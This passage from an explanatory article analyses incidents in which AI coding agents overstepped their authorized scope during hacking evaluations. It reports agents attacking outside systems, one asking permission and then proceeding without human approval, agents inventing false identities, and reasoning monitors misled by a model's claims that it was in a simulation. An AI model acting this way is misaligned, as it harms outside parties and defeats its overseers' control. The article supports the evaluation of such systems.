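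OpenAI says in its own safety documentation that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and keeping within its authorized scope. It bases this partly on a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, because an agent may improve on ordinary work and get worse in hard hacking tests. Suppose, to invent some rates for ordinary tasks, that Sol oversteps in 1 per cent of them and Astra in 0.2 per cent, and take TNW's figures for the hard ones:

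| Share of tasks that are hard hacking tests | Sol oversteps in | Astra oversteps in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01% of tasks | 0.23% of tasks |
| 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 3.1% |

With these numbers, Astra is the better choice for a company that seldom asks for anything like hacking, but the worse one for a security firm that does such work every day. An agent's average over one kind of work isn't enough to predict how it will behave in another.

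The gap between 29.2 and 6.3 per cent may also exaggerate the difference in willingness, because Astra is the more skilled hacker. If both models had tried in 30 per cent of runs, Astra would have reached its figure by completing nearly every attempt, and Sol by completing about a fifth. Reporting attempts separately from completed attacks would help to distinguish willingness from skill.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra asked for permission in some simulated tests and then went on without a human's approval. Socket sells protection against this kind of attack and has a reason to emphasize it, but the detail is important because an agent that asks has noticed that it may lack permission. Its next step is therefore harder to explain as a misunderstanding about scope.

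A full simulation can include only the outsiders that somebody thought of, the same limit Bird and Layzell saw in simulated circuits. Anthropic says that before these incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its scope. It has now added one. Evaluators can recreate a past incident fairly well this way, but they may have no simulation that resembles the next one. The simulation also has to run on a sealed machine, or it becomes an open test by accident, as Anthropic's did.

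### A failure of infrastructure or of the model?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (alignment is the match between what a model does and what its developers want). Its models had used an open connection after being told there wasn't one, whereas OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described the British incident as AISI accidentally attacking other companies while running models with their safety filters off. On this view, the people who ran the tests caused the damage, and the models behaved much as expected.

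Anthropic changed its mind in September. It still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now says the models' behaviour was misaligned, and that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. Since this revision makes Anthropic's product look worse, it is more credible than the first verdict. OpenAI blames both its models' behaviour and its missing safeguards.

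The experiments support this mixed answer because changing either the model or the test made a large difference, so neither can be the whole explanation. In the simulated copy of the PyPI incident, the rate of severe harm ranged from about 30 to 80 per cent across models in the same surroundings. With Mythos 5 held fixed, a well-timed reminder of the scope raised the share of runs that stopped from 0 to 90 per cent.

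Test design contributed to the other incidents too. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before July. OpenAI says these made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But AISI adds that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed, and most people faced with an impossible task don't invent false identities to get round it.

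Which failure matters more depends on the decision being made. Evaluators owe outsiders a sealed test regardless of the model, because evaluators control the network. A developer deciding whether to release a model should give more weight to how it behaved once it had reason to think its target was real, since customers will also make mistakes with their networks. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, and AISI intends to have METR review the British incident. These reviews may settle some of what the agents understood and when.

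The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse. Anthropic tried out monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it. The billing company should therefore not rely on its coding agent's account of where it is running. Before each test, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine, a check that doesn't depend on what the agent believes.
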